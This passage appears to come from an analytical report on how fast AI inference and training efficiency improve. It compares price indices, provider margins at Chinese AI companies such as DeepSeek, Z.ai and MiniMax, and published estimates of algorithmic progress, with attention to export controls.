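The size of the effect depends on how the analyst handles uncertainty in the capability estimates. Zhu's main method draws 20 plausible values for each model and combines the results. This weakens the measured link between capability and price, so the index changes more slowly. The simplest alternative treats each estimate as exact. Another, regression calibration, moves the least certain estimates towards the average for models that entered in the same month. Zhu does not claim to know which method is right.

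| Method | Log fall a year, all ten anchors | Log fall a year, without the six |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible values (main method) | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) |
| Estimates at face value | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) |

Under the main method the drop from 0.51 to 0.34 is itself within the margin of error. Under the other two it is not.

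Changing the capability scale can change the index even when the models stay in the same order, because the premium for capability depends on the distances between models. Suppose a small model costs $1, a large one costs $4, and the scale puts them one unit apart. One unit of capability then corresponds to a fourfold increase in price. If a new model is one unit better than the large one and also costs $4, the index records a fourfold fall in price. Now suppose a different scale puts the small and large models two units apart but still puts the new model one unit above the large one. Each unit then corresponds to only a doubling in price, so the index records a twofold fall.

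Removing the six anchors had a similar effect in Zhu's data. With the estimates taken at face value, the average gain in capability rose only from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations, but the typical premium fell from 1.00 to 0.48. Two leaderboards that rank the same model first can therefore imply very different rates of price decline.

The reduced scale may not be clean either. It keeps the three anchors recent enough for the test Zhu originally planned, and the paper's appendix shows that this test flagged all three.

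Contamination could more directly distort threshold estimates, many of which rely on GPQA Diamond. A single cheap model that has trained on the benchmark's questions can pass the threshold and set a record-low price, even if it does poorly on other work. Epoch AI raises the related concern that distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more brittle overall.

### The OECD's index and a study of price tiers

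The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has built its own index. André, Bétin and colleagues (2025), in *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, report that quality-adjusted prices for text, image and audio models fell by about 80% in two years. Zhu dates the fall to March 2023 to January 2025 and converts it to 0.88 a year in logs, or 2.4x a year. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets*, a policy brief of June 2026, reports a fall of nearly 80% for text models alone between January 2024 and April 2026, which is about 2x a year.

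These rates are close to Zhu's, although much of the OECD's data comes from earlier months. According to the method note for the OECD's *AIKoD data*, the database behind the index, the price of a model is the average across the cloud providers that sell it. A buyer who shops around would pay less. The quality measure is a weighted average of several benchmark scores, so it shares the problems of contamination and spacing. According to the note, limited access to some countries' markets, including China's, may also leave gaps in the data.

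The database's adjustment for reasoning models is meant to account for the hidden reasoning tokens that customers pay for. But the formula in the note multiplies the output price by the ratio of visible tokens to all output tokens, which would make a reasoning model look cheaper than it is. The ratio may be inverted in the note by mistake. If the OECD calculates prices as written, its index could overstate the fall in prices as reasoning models spread.

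*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) fits separate trends to three price tiers, using 60 prices from 2020 to 2026. Input prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier, every 1.5 years in the middle tier and every 3.6 years among flagship models. These are annual falls of 1.9x, 1.6x and 1.2x. The flagship figure means very little, since the trend explains only 3% of the variation in those prices. Du attributes this to reasoning models, which entered the market at high prices.

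The tiers are a more serious problem. Du defines them by price, so a model much cheaper than its predecessor can land in a lower tier, and its predecessor's tier then shows no fall in price. The study also applies its limits inconsistently. The middle tier is supposed to run from $0.50 to $5 per million input tokens, but its typical price path starts with GPT-4 at $30.

Du's three trends do not hold quality fixed. In the same study, Du separately uses a rough quality score to calculate the cost of equivalent quality, which fell by 99.3% between early 2023 and late 2025. That is a decline of about 6x a year, far faster than in any of the tiers.

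### The estimates in common units

In logarithms, a fall of 13x a year is 2.56, against 0.51 for Zhu's main result.

| Estimate | What it follows | Period | Log fall a year | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu, matched models | Token prices of existing models | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07x |
| Zhu, hedonic | Token prices across the whole list | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 1.7x (1.1x to 2.4x) |
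| André and colleagues | Quality-adjusted prices of text, image and audio models | Mar 2023 to Jan 2025 | 0.88 | 2.4x |
| OECD, 2026 update | Quality-adjusted token prices of text models | Jan 2024 to Apr 2026 | About 0.7 | About 2x |
| Du, three tiers | Token prices, no quality adjustment | 2020 to 2026 | 0.19 to 0.63 | 1.2x to 1.9x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a fixed GPQA Diamond score, cost-frontier models | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 1.67 | 5.3x |
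| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest way to reach fixed scores, counting tokens | 2023 to 2026 | 2.56 | 13x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Lowest token price at fixed scores | Various, to early 2025 | 2.2 to 6.8 | 9x to 900x |

The choice between 1.7x and 13x matters more over longer periods. Over three years, the first compounds to a fall of about 4.6x and the second to about 2,200x.

The results differ partly because the threshold series tracks only the lowest price for a given capability, while the index combines many listings. If a new model offers an existing capability at a tenth of the previous lowest price, the threshold series immediately falls by 90%. The same model might lower an index of about 300 listings by less than 1%. The index falls substantially only when many listings offer more for the money.

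This cannot be the whole explanation, because Zhu also tracked the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability and found declines far smaller than 13x. The price fell 1.6x a year (0.46 in log terms) when the level was the median for January 2025, and 2.3x (0.84) when it was the 75th percentile. Both declines are close to the hedonic results.

The periods differ too. Most of the fall in the price of matching GPT-4's performance on GPQA Diamond came in the spring of 2024, before Zhu's main series begins. Emberson and Roodman also include performance levels that had only just become available, where costs fall fastest, while Zhu's check used levels that models had already reached by January 2025. Emberson and Roodman also count the tokens each answer uses, which Zhu's main index leaves out. Nobody has measured how much each of these differences contributes.

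The choice of method can change how AI compares with earlier technologies. Pplware reports Epoch AI's comparison figures as 1.51x a year for computing between 1940 and 2001 and 1.84x for DNA sequencing between 2001 and 2025. AI is far ahead of both at 13x, but at Zhu's 1.7x it is slightly ahead of computing and behind DNA sequencing.

The threshold rates better indicate what efficient methods make possible for a developer short of chips, who can copy the cheapest approach and ignore the rest. Zhu's 1.7x therefore doesn't show that technical progress is slow. But the threshold rates also reflect cheaper hardware and lower profit margins.

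## Separating efficiency from hardware, competition and subsidy

To find the efficiency rate, analysts have to remove the effects of cheaper chips and changing profit margins from the fall in prices. Gundlach and colleagues estimate an efficiency gain of about 3x a year, assuming that companies hosting open-weight models charge close to what it costs them. That assumption is plausible but largely untested.

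### The parts of a price

The price of a task is the product of four terms:

price per task = tokens per task × compute per token × cost per unit of compute × markup

Compute per token is about two operations for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The cost per unit of compute is what the provider pays for an hour of chip time, divided by the operations the chip actually performs in that hour, which are usually far fewer than its peak speed allows. The markup is price divided by cost, so a provider that sells at cost has a markup of 1.

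A model with 18 billion active parameters needs 3.6 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token, or 3.6 × 10¹⁴ for a task in which it writes 10,000 tokens. If an H100 runs at a tenth of its peak speed because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory, it finishes the task in 3.6 seconds. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the task costs the provider 0.2 cents, and a customer charged 1.5 times that cost pays 0.3 cents.

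The price would halve if the model generated 5,000 tokens instead, if it had 9 billion active parameters, if better software doubled the chip's useful work, or if the rent fell to $1. The provider could also halve it by cutting the markup to 0.75, which means selling 25% below cost. The customer would see the same new price in every case.

| Term | Is it algorithmic efficiency? | What outsiders can observe |
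|---|---|---|
| Tokens per task | Yes | The count, when a tester runs the model and publishes it |
| Compute per token | Yes | Active parameters, for open-weight models |
| Share of the chip's peak speed in use | Partly: software can raise it, but so can more customers or faster memory | Very little, unless the provider discloses it |
| Cost of an hour on the chip | No | Rental prices for common chips |
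| Markup | No | Gross margins of listed companies, for whole lines of business |

Software that keeps a chip busier reduces the chip-hours per task but not the operations per token, so it would not count as efficiency if we measured strictly in FLOP. We count it because saving chip-hours this way helps a company that cannot buy enough chips as much as saving them by doing less arithmetic. Gundlach and colleagues also use a broad definition, under which algorithmic progress is any technical progress that does not come from hardware.

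### From 5.3x to about 3x

Anyone with suitable chips can host an open-weight model, so competition should push its price towards the cost of serving it. The developer of a closed model has no rival selling the same product, so it can start with a high markup and cut it later. Gundlach and colleagues therefore use the price trend among open-weight models to measure combined progress in technology and hardware, then remove the hardware part using a published estimate of how fast chips improve. The table gives annual factors for models on the cost frontier.

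| Step | GPQA Diamond | AIME practice papers |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.32x | 11.66x |
| Open-weight models only | 4.60x | 4.68x |
| Open-weight models, after the hardware adjustment | 3.22x | 3.28x |
| 90% interval for the adjusted figure | 1.54 to 6.75 | 1.36 to 7.89 |

On GPQA Diamond, the drop from 5.32x to 4.60x implies a competition factor of 1.15 a year. On a log scale, algorithms account for 70% of the total fall in price, hardware for 21% and competition for 9%. On the AIME papers, the competition factor is 2.5, and algorithms account for 48%, hardware for 15% and competition for 37%. The two benchmarks give similar estimates of the efficiency gain but different estimates of how much competition has lowered prices.

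The competition factor is the weakest part of this calculation. The sample of all models includes the open-weight ones, so comparing it with the open-weight sample probably understates the difference between open and closed models. The difference may also not be due to competition. If closed developers found better methods and kept them secret, their costs would fall faster than those of open-weight models, and the calculation would count the extra progress as shrinking profit. Because the leading closed developers are American, this mistake would hide part of the American advantage.

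Gundlach and colleagues make a small error in their hardware adjustment. They multiply by 0.7 because they assume the cost of a given amount of computing falls 30% a year. Their source is a 2024 Epoch AI estimate titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*. A 30% gain in performance per dollar reduces the cost of a given amount of computing to 1/1.3 of its previous level, a fall of about 23%. Dividing 4.60 by 1.3 gives an efficiency gain of 3.54x, with an interval of 1.69 to 7.42.

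The choice of hardware trend matters more. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) fits trends to Nvidia's data-centre chips from 2007 to 2025. Arithmetic speed per dollar, at the 16-bit precision common in AI, rose by 40.8% a year, while memory bandwidth per dollar rose by only 4.6% to 7.8%, depending on the type of memory. Dividing the 4.60x by the arithmetic trend gives an efficiency gain of 3.3x, and dividing it by the memory trend gives 4.3x to 4.4x. Memory speed often limits inference, so the higher figures may be closer to the truth. But these trends use launch prices, and many hosts rent their chips at rates that depend on demand. If rents held steady from 2024 to 2025, hardware costs did not fall for these hosts, and the full 4.60x would count as efficiency.

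In an earlier analysis on the forum LessWrong, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues avoided having to adjust for hardware by comparing old and new open-weight models at their mid-2025 prices. Hosts run both on the same generation of chips, so cheaper hardware cannot explain why a newer model costs less. A regression showed token prices falling 3x to 4x a year. Tracking the cheapest model in each band of scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, gave 7x to 28x, with a geometric mean of about 12x.

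The higher figures may exaggerate progress. In their later paper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the lowest price of an old model sometimes rises because the cheapest hosts stop offering it. A price list from a single date would then show only the rates of the more expensive hosts that remain. The mid-2025 analysis also used prices per token, which don't reflect the growing length of answers.

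Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats the 3.22x as the only one of four published estimates that measures inference efficiency directly, but gives it only half the weight in a combined figure because it comes from a few open models over a short period. Three estimates for training make up the other half. The combined figure is about 2.5x a year, with a range of 1.5x to 7.5x.

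### Progress disappears without the frontier filter

The figure of about 3x applies only to open-weight models on the cost frontier. When Gundlach and colleagues include every open-weight model with a GPQA Diamond score, the price falls by 1.21x a year before the hardware adjustment. The adjustment lowers this to 0.85x, which would mean efficiency got slightly worse. With a hardware factor of 1.3 instead, the result is 0.93x. The 90% interval for the 0.85x estimate is 0.43 to 1.70, so the data neither show a modest gain nor rule one out. On AIME, the same calculation gives a gain of 1.86x, with an interval of 0.96 to 3.61.

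Some of the gap between 3.22x and 0.85x comes from models that weren't built to achieve GPQA Diamond scores cheaply. Buyers who care about cost can ignore these models.

But the filter also creates some of the decline, because getting onto the cost frontier becomes harder as more models come out. Suppose technology stood still and the log prices of equally good models varied at random with a standard deviation of 1, so that a typical model cost between about 0.4 and 2.7 times the middle price. The cheapest of 30 such models would typically cost about 40% as much as the cheapest of 5, so an analyst who tracked the record low would see a large fall in price without any technical progress. Nobody has estimated how much of the 3.22x comes from this effect.

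The frontier rate is still the more relevant one for estimating how far efficiency offsets chip restrictions, because it measures how fast the best practice improves. But not every Chinese developer necessarily gets three times as much out of its chips each year.

### Do hosts charge what it costs them?

A constant markup does not affect the measured rate. A host that charges twice its cost in both 2024 and 2025 shows the same percentage fall in price as one that sells at cost. The measured rate is wrong only if markups change over the period. If the typical markup fell from 2 to 1.2 times cost between April 2024 and November 2025, that alone would have lowered prices by 1.38x a year, and the true efficiency gain would be about 2.6x a year instead of 3.54x.

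Prices for the same open-weight model vary considerably between hosts, which suggests that the hosts are not all selling an identical product at cost. Gundlach and colleagues note that the developers of open models often charge much more than outside hosts such as DeepInfra, possibly because customers trust the developers more to run their own models. The researchers use each model's lowest available price to get closer to cost.

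One reason for the variation is speed. A host can process many customers' requests together, so the chip reads the model's parameters from memory once for the whole batch. Larger batches lower the cost per token but make each customer wait longer. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that many hosts set their prices for fast service, but hope that choosing the cheapest host reduces the problem. It probably does, but even the cheapest host may have offered faster service in 2025 than in 2024. In that case, its costs fell less than its technology would have allowed, and the estimate is too low.

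Hosts also pay for idle chips. If a chip costs $2 an hour and can produce a million tokens in that time, a million tokens cost $2 when the chip is always busy and $5 when customers use only 40% of its capacity. If use then rises to 80%, the cost per token halves without any technical progress. Demand for AI grew quickly over these years, so treating the savings from busier chips as efficiency gains makes the estimate too high.

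Promotional prices are harder to deal with. Gundlach and colleagues removed models with a price of zero, which they took to be promotions, but a model sold at half its cost stays in the data. The frontier filter makes this worse, because a price below cost is more likely to set a record, and later models priced to cover their costs may then fail to qualify. A host may also sell below cost for years with its investors' money. This doesn't affect the trend if the loss per token stays the same proportion of cost, but if that proportion grows, the resulting fall in price would look like technical progress.

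Even if the price of a distilled model matches the cost of serving it, part of the saving comes from using more compute in training. The same is true of small models trained for unusually long. Tadepalli cites an estimate that reducing inference compute tenfold in this way takes ten to a hundred times as much training compute. A developer with plenty of chips can easily supply that extra compute, whereas a company with few may have to rely on models that others have already trained.

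An efficiency gain of about 3x a year is a reasonable central estimate for the best open-weight models in 2024 and 2025. The published interval, about 1.5x to 7x, covers only statistical error. Most of the doubts about markups, idle chips and the frontier filter suggest the true rate is lower.

### How low are Chinese margins?

Comparing two companies' prices is riskier than comparing one market's prices over time, because a constant difference in markup no longer cancels out. Many people suspect that Chinese developers sell at a loss, which could mean that they charge less than it costs to serve a request, or that they cover this cost but not the cost of developing the model. Only the first would make inference look more efficient than it is. The relevant figure is therefore gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers.

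Several Chinese companies cut their prices sharply in 2024, and the accounts of two that later listed in Hong Kong point to very thin margins that year. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had a gross margin of 3.3% on its cloud platform, according to Yicai Global's *Zhipu’s Stock Soars After Chinese AI Startup's Annual Revenue More Than Doubles*. MiniMax had a gross margin of 12.2% across its whole business, as Digital Today reports. Low margins therefore explain part of the difference between these companies' prices and those of more profitable rivals.

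But falling margins cannot explain why prices kept falling. MiniMax's gross margin was −24.7% in 2023, then rose by almost 37 percentage points in a year of fierce price competition, so its costs must have fallen relative to its prices. Better technology may have reduced those costs, or MiniMax may simply have had more customers to keep its chips busy, since its revenue grew from $3.5 million to $30.5 million.

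DeepSeek published much more detailed figures in early 2025. They cover the 24 hours to noon on 28 February, when its V3 and R1 models processed 608 billion input tokens and produced 168 billion output tokens. DeepSeek used an average of 226.75 servers with eight H800 chips each. The Decoder reports that the company assumed a rent of $2 per chip-hour, which gives a daily cost of $87,072:

226.75 servers × 8 chips × 24 hours × $2 = $87,072

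At R1's list prices, the same tokens would have brought in $562,027. DeepSeek described the difference as a profit margin of 545%, which is profit as a percentage of cost. Gross margin is usually defined as a percentage of revenue, which would make it 84.5%.

Capital Brief's *China's DeepSeek reveals massive 'theoretical' margins* quotes DeepSeek as saying that its actual revenue was "substantially lower" than the theoretical figure because it charged for only some of its services. V3 was also cheaper than R1. But DeepSeek needed only 15.5% of the theoretical revenue to cover its chip costs, so the disclosure points to low costs. A customer who paid R1's full price was not getting a subsidised service.

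The cost figure leaves out staff, research and model training. It also includes no idle chips, because DeepSeek moved servers to research and training at night, when demand fell. A pure hosting company could not do this. Paying for the 278 servers DeepSeek used at peak demand for 24 hours would have cost $106,752, which would still leave a theoretical gross margin of 81%. DeepSeek also served 56.3% of the input tokens from a store of text it had already processed, which takes far less computation. A host whose customers send more varied requests would save less.

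These figures make it hard to attribute R1's low price to margins alone. Per token, R1 was about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1. If DeepSeek's account is accurate, serving R1 cost 15.5% of R1's price, or about 0.6% of o1's. OpenAI would have needed a gross margin of more than 99% on o1 to match that cost. A margin that high is implausible, so R1 was almost certainly cheaper to serve per token. The comparison doesn't show whether this was due to a smaller model, better software or cheaper chips. It also depends on DeepSeek's own figures for a single day, now well over a year old.

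### Higher prices in 2026

Z.ai later raised its prices by 30% and ended discounts for new customers in February 2026, according to CnTechPost's *Chinese AI star Zhipu sees wider loss on R&D spending* (2026). The Star's *What Zhipu and MiniMax's first post-IPO earnings say* (2026) puts the increase for the whole first quarter at 83% and reports that the number of requests still rose by 400%. By late summer, the average price had roughly doubled since the start of the year.

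Those last figures come from Z.ai's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which also reports that inference cost per token had fallen 80% since the start of the year. The gross margin on Z.ai's cloud platform was 24.6% in the first half of 2026, up from 18.9% in 2025.

These numbers cannot all describe the same tokens over the same period. With a margin of 18.9%, a token that sold for 100 cost about 81 to serve. An 80% cut would lower that cost to 16, and selling the token at the increased price of 201 would then give a margin of 92%. But the reported margin was 24.6%, which at a price of 201 means the token cost about 152 to serve, 87% more than before.

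Timing may explain much of the discrepancy. The margin covers January to June, but the price increase runs to the date of the announcement, and Z.ai first moved very heavy traffic to a cluster of Chinese chips with a model it released in August. The 80% figure may also apply only to some models or chips. Until Z.ai publishes the cost and price of the same set of tokens, the figure is not a usable measure of efficiency.

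Z.ai's margin was around zero in the first half of 2025, so the company was selling access to its models at about cost. The margin later improved, and Yicai Global reports that Z.ai's chief executive credited engineering improvements for the rise over 2025. The margin alone can't confirm this, because it depends on price as well as cost. Cost per token equals price per token multiplied by one minus the margin, so a rise in margin from 3.3% to 19% implies that cost per token fell by 16% if prices stayed the same, and by 58% if prices halved.

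MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026) reports a gross margin of 17.9%, up from 12.1% a year earlier, and credits more efficient infrastructure. However, Digital Today puts the margin for all of 2025 at 25.4%, which implies about 34% in the second half of that year, so the margin roughly halved in the first half of 2026. The fall could reflect more expensive chips, lower prices or a different mix of products, since the company also sells video generation and chat companions.

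Neither company comes close to covering what it spends on developing models. MiniMax counts cloud computing for training as research and development, so this spending does not reduce its gross margin. After adjusting for items such as share-based pay, it lost $293 million on revenue of $117 million, so it would have had to charge about 3.5 times as much for the same sales to break even. Z.ai had an adjusted loss of 1.96 billion yuan on revenue of 0.95 billion, so it would have had to charge about 3.1 times as much. Investors are therefore heavily subsidising model development, while customers roughly cover the cost of inference. Gross margins would not reveal any help that lowers the companies' own bills, such as cheap electricity or public funding for data centres.

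The price increases of 2026 point to scarcity and an attempt to earn more per token. Z.ai cites persistent limits on the worldwide supply of computing power. A company that cannot serve all its customers can raise prices to limit demand, even as each token becomes cheaper to produce. An analyst who inferred efficiency from prices would conclude that Z.ai's technology had got worse. Similarly, companies with spare chips may have set some of the low prices of 2024 and 2025 to attract customers.

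### Measures that avoid prices

The number of tokens a given chip processes per second is a more direct measure of inference efficiency. DeepSeek's disclosure contains one of the few public figures from a large commercial service. According to The Decoder, each server of eight H800s could process about 73,700 input tokens or generate about 14,800 output tokens a second. Each chip could therefore generate about 1,850 output tokens a second, or 6.7 million an hour. At $2 an hour per chip, a million output tokens cost about 30 cents and a million input tokens about 6 cents.

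At these speeds, processing the day's input takes about 95 servers and producing the output takes about 131. The total of 226 is almost exactly the number DeepSeek reported.

Dividing tokens per task by this speed gives the chip time. A task that needs 10,000 output tokens takes 5.4 seconds on one H800, ignoring the input. If the model gets three-quarters of such tasks right, each correct answer takes 7.2 seconds on average. An analyst could measure the efficiency gain without knowing rents or markups by running an older and a newer model with similar scores on the same chip and taking the ratio of their times. The test would have to fix prompt length and the speed each user receives, since larger batches raise the chip's total output.

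Z.ai similarly reports that its engineers tripled the performance of its service on the same Chinese chips, partly by using spare arithmetic capacity to make up for slow memory. The company also describes this as a 300% improvement, which would mean a fourfold increase. Both figures are relative to its first working version on unfamiliar hardware, so much of the gain may have been catching up with what engineers already achieve on Nvidia chips. Z.ai says only that the cost per token for programming work is now comparable to that of mainstream imported chips.

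Open-weight models have public active parameter counts, so researchers can check for efficiency gains without running the models. Gundlach and colleagues split the fall in inference prices into a drop in the number of active parameters needed for a given score and a drop in the cost per parameter. Fewer active parameters mean fewer operations per token, which is algorithmic efficiency in the strict sense. The trend differed greatly between strong and weak models. Parameter counts also leave out answer length, and a small model that reasons at length may need more computation per task than a large one that answers at once.

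Energy per correct answer depends on both answer length and accuracy. Suppose a chip draws 700 watts and takes 5.4 seconds per task. It uses about 3,800 joules per task, or 5,000 joules per correct answer if three-quarters of the answers are right. But newer chips do more work per joule. Del Sozzo and colleagues fitted trends to the fastest Nvidia chip of each year and found that arithmetic speed per watt rose by 55% a year. Energy comparisons therefore need the same chip, or a correction for differences in chip efficiency.

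Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2025) made such a correction in *Intelligence per watt*, a study of AI models that run on users' own devices. Gundlach and colleagues cite its result as a 3.1x gain from 2023 to 2025 and call it similar to their own estimate of 3x a year. But 3.1x over two years is only about 1.8x a year. They also compare the result with the 1.7x annual price fall they found for the weakest models, which is a better match. The 1.8x rate is still within the interval of 1.54 to 6.75 for GPQA Diamond. The study covers smaller models and measures energy instead of cost, so it doesn't refute the 3x estimate, but it is another reason to think that estimate may be too high for most models.

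### Interpreting a Chinese price cut

Suppose a Chinese provider cuts its price from $4 to $1 per million tokens. The table shows three ways this could happen.

| Situation | Tokens per chip-hour | Cost of a chip-hour | Cost per million tokens | Price | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1 million | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | 50% |
| More efficient model or software | 4 million | $2.00 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 50% |
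| Subsidy | 1 million | $2.00 | $2.00 | $1.00 | −100% |
| Cheap older chips | 1 million | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 | 50% |

The company's accounts would show the subsidy if they reported the margin for this service separately. They would not distinguish efficiency from cheap chips, because the margin is 50% in both cases. We need the number of tokens per chip-hour on a named type of chip to do that.

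The difference matters for export controls. A provider that produces four times as many tokens per chip-hour can serve four times as many customers with the same chips. A provider whose older chips have low accounting costs can't serve any more customers than before, and it will have to pay current prices to expand. Subsidies don't add capacity either, and they can worsen a shortage by attracting more users.

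The accounting cost of an older chip can also understate the cost of using it. A company that bought H800s in 2023 may have written off much of their cost, so an extra hour costs it little beyond electricity. But H800s are also good for training, and the company's researchers cannot use them while they are serving customers. When chips are scarce, that lost hour may be worth far more than the market rent. The loss is smaller for an H20 or a Chinese chip that is poorly suited to training. DeepSeek's assumption of $2 an hour avoids part of this problem because it is based on market rent, not on what the company originally paid.

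Open-weight models allow another test, because other companies can host them. If independent hosts renting Nvidia chips match the developer's low price and stay in business, the model itself is probably cheap to run. If only the developer charges so little, subsidy or unusually cheap hardware becomes a more likely explanation. Gundlach and colleagues found that developers of open models often charge more than the cheapest hosts, the opposite of what we would expect if developers routinely subsidized prices. This finding is not specific to Chinese developers, so the comparison needs repeating for each model.

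In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of GLM-5.2, and it claims that the new model performs better. Flash has a new design with 18 billion active parameters and needs less computation to handle long texts, which suggests a real efficiency gain. But it also runs on Chinese chips whose cost to Z.ai is not public, and the company's latest accounts end in June, before the release. Separating the effects of efficiency, hardware and pricing decisions would require knowing the speed of both models on the same chip, the rent or purchase price of the Chinese chips, and the gross margin on Flash alone.

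## Efficiency gains in training

Providers publish inference prices, but training has no equivalent, so researchers measure training efficiency directly in compute. They choose a level of performance, work out how much compute developers needed to reach it at different dates, and express the reduction as an annual factor. Chip prices and profit margins don't affect this measure. However, developers of closed models rarely disclose their compute, and published rates of improvement differ by an order of magnitude.

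### Estimates of the annual rate

In an early measurement, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image classifier, had fallen 44-fold by 2019. Efficiency doubled every 16 months, which means it grew by a factor of about 1.7 a year.

For language models, the usual baseline is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. They fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, using each one's size, training data and date to explain how well it predicts text. As Tadepalli reports, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7x a year, usually rounded to 3x, with a range of 1.8x to 6.3x. Epoch AI's *The least understood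 driver of AI progress* gives a later interval, from updated data, of 1.5x to 64x.

The 2024 study assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any one time. Parker Whitfill, who has co-written another estimate, objects that this could bias the result in either direction. If the companies with the most chips also have the best engineers, their models do better for both reasons, and a regression on compute and dates cannot correctly separate the two effects. One of the study's authors, who wrote the Epoch AI article, accepts that progress could be as much as nine times slower than the study found.

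Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, much as Zhu did for the price index. They then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The slope k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share methods and data. They tracked b over time among the most capable models, excluding distilled ones. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, one year of better methods raised capability as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

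This estimate depends heavily on k, which is estimated from only four models in each generation. Using the k from Llama 2 gives a rate of 4x a year, while using the k from Llama 3.1 gives 20x. A low k produces a high rate because, if extra compute adds little capability, better methods must account for more of the observed improvement. With statistical error included, the range is 1x to 50x a year. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

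Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) estimated 3x, with an interval of 2x to 40x, from the length of tasks that models can complete. None of these estimates fully captures improvements in post-training, the stage that turns a model into a reasoning model, because developers disclose little about the compute it takes. Epoch AI's author guesses that the rate for all training is around 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x, but says this guess might change from day to day.

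### Why catching up is faster

The highest estimates measure catch-up, which is how fast the compute needed for a capability falls after someone has reached it. In December 2025 Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, suggested that the compute needed might fall by as much as 60x a year. Epoch AI lists his median result as 16x and his overall guess as 20x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. His method resembles the threshold method for prices, but fits lines to training compute.

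With so few models on each line, the results can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed similarly, and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that fivefold gain repeated every month for a year, training would become about 244 million times more efficient.

There are still good reasons to expect fast catch-up. A follower can train on the outputs of a model that already has the capability. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for 3% of the training compute. Researchers normally count only the smaller model's compute, so the whole saving appears as an efficiency gain even though someone had to train the teacher. The leader also usually trains the strongest model it can, passing many capability levels on the way, rather than trying to reach a particular level with little compute. A follower can aim at one of those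 levels, knows that it is attainable, and can often read how others reached it.

Distillation doesn't help the leader in the same way. Suppose the best existing model took 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Distillation might let a follower match it with 10²⁴, but a leader with another 10²⁵ FLOP has no stronger model to distill. A catch-up rate of 16x therefore supports the absolute claim that a restricted developer will reach today's capabilities, but it would exaggerate progress at the frontier if applied to every developer's effective compute.

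Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, found a similar difference among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The smallest amount of compute that reached 15% on MMLU-Pro, after a correction for guessing, fell 50-fold among the main developers and almost 8,000-fold when they included small developers. Even spread over the full 30 months, those are rates of 4.8x and 36x a year. Progress shared by the whole field raised efficiency only 7.5x between the first and last parts of the period, or about 3.5x a year. Their regression places all of that shared gain before mid-2024, which shows how rough such estimates are.

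Hernandez and Brown's rate also depends on the chosen performance target. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) showed that it could vary about tenfold between easy and difficult targets. Early models can reach an easy target by using more compute, so better algorithms appear to contribute less.

### Gains that grow with compute

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tests whether efficiency improves by the same factor for everyone, as an annual rate suggests. It rebuilds older methods to identify which innovations produced the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 baseline study implies for 2012 to 2023.

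Researchers started with a small transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and replaced its modern components with older ones. They changed the activation functions, the way the model represents word order, the normalization that keeps its internal numbers stable, and the optimizer and learning-rate schedule that control how it learns. For each change, they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy in predicting text. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than 2x. All the tested improvements together reduced it by 7.9x compared with an LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, but multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7x. Because the gains partly overlap, multiplying the savings that papers report overstates progress.

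The researchers then trained both designs at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29x as much to reach a higher level. Extrapolating to about 10²² FLOP, which they take as a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, they estimate that the transformer's advantage is 352x. The Chinchilla rule of 2022, under which developers increase training text in proportion to model size, adds another 3.7x at that scale. Everything else they counted adds 2.6x.

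The total efficiency gain is about 3,360x over 11 years, or 2.1x a year. The 2024 study's estimate of 22,000x, spread over the same period, is 2.5x a year, so the two agree fairly well at large scale. But the transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88% of the gain on a log scale, and both help more as compute budgets grow. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain may be only 20x, less than the 32x by which hardware typically improves in a decade.

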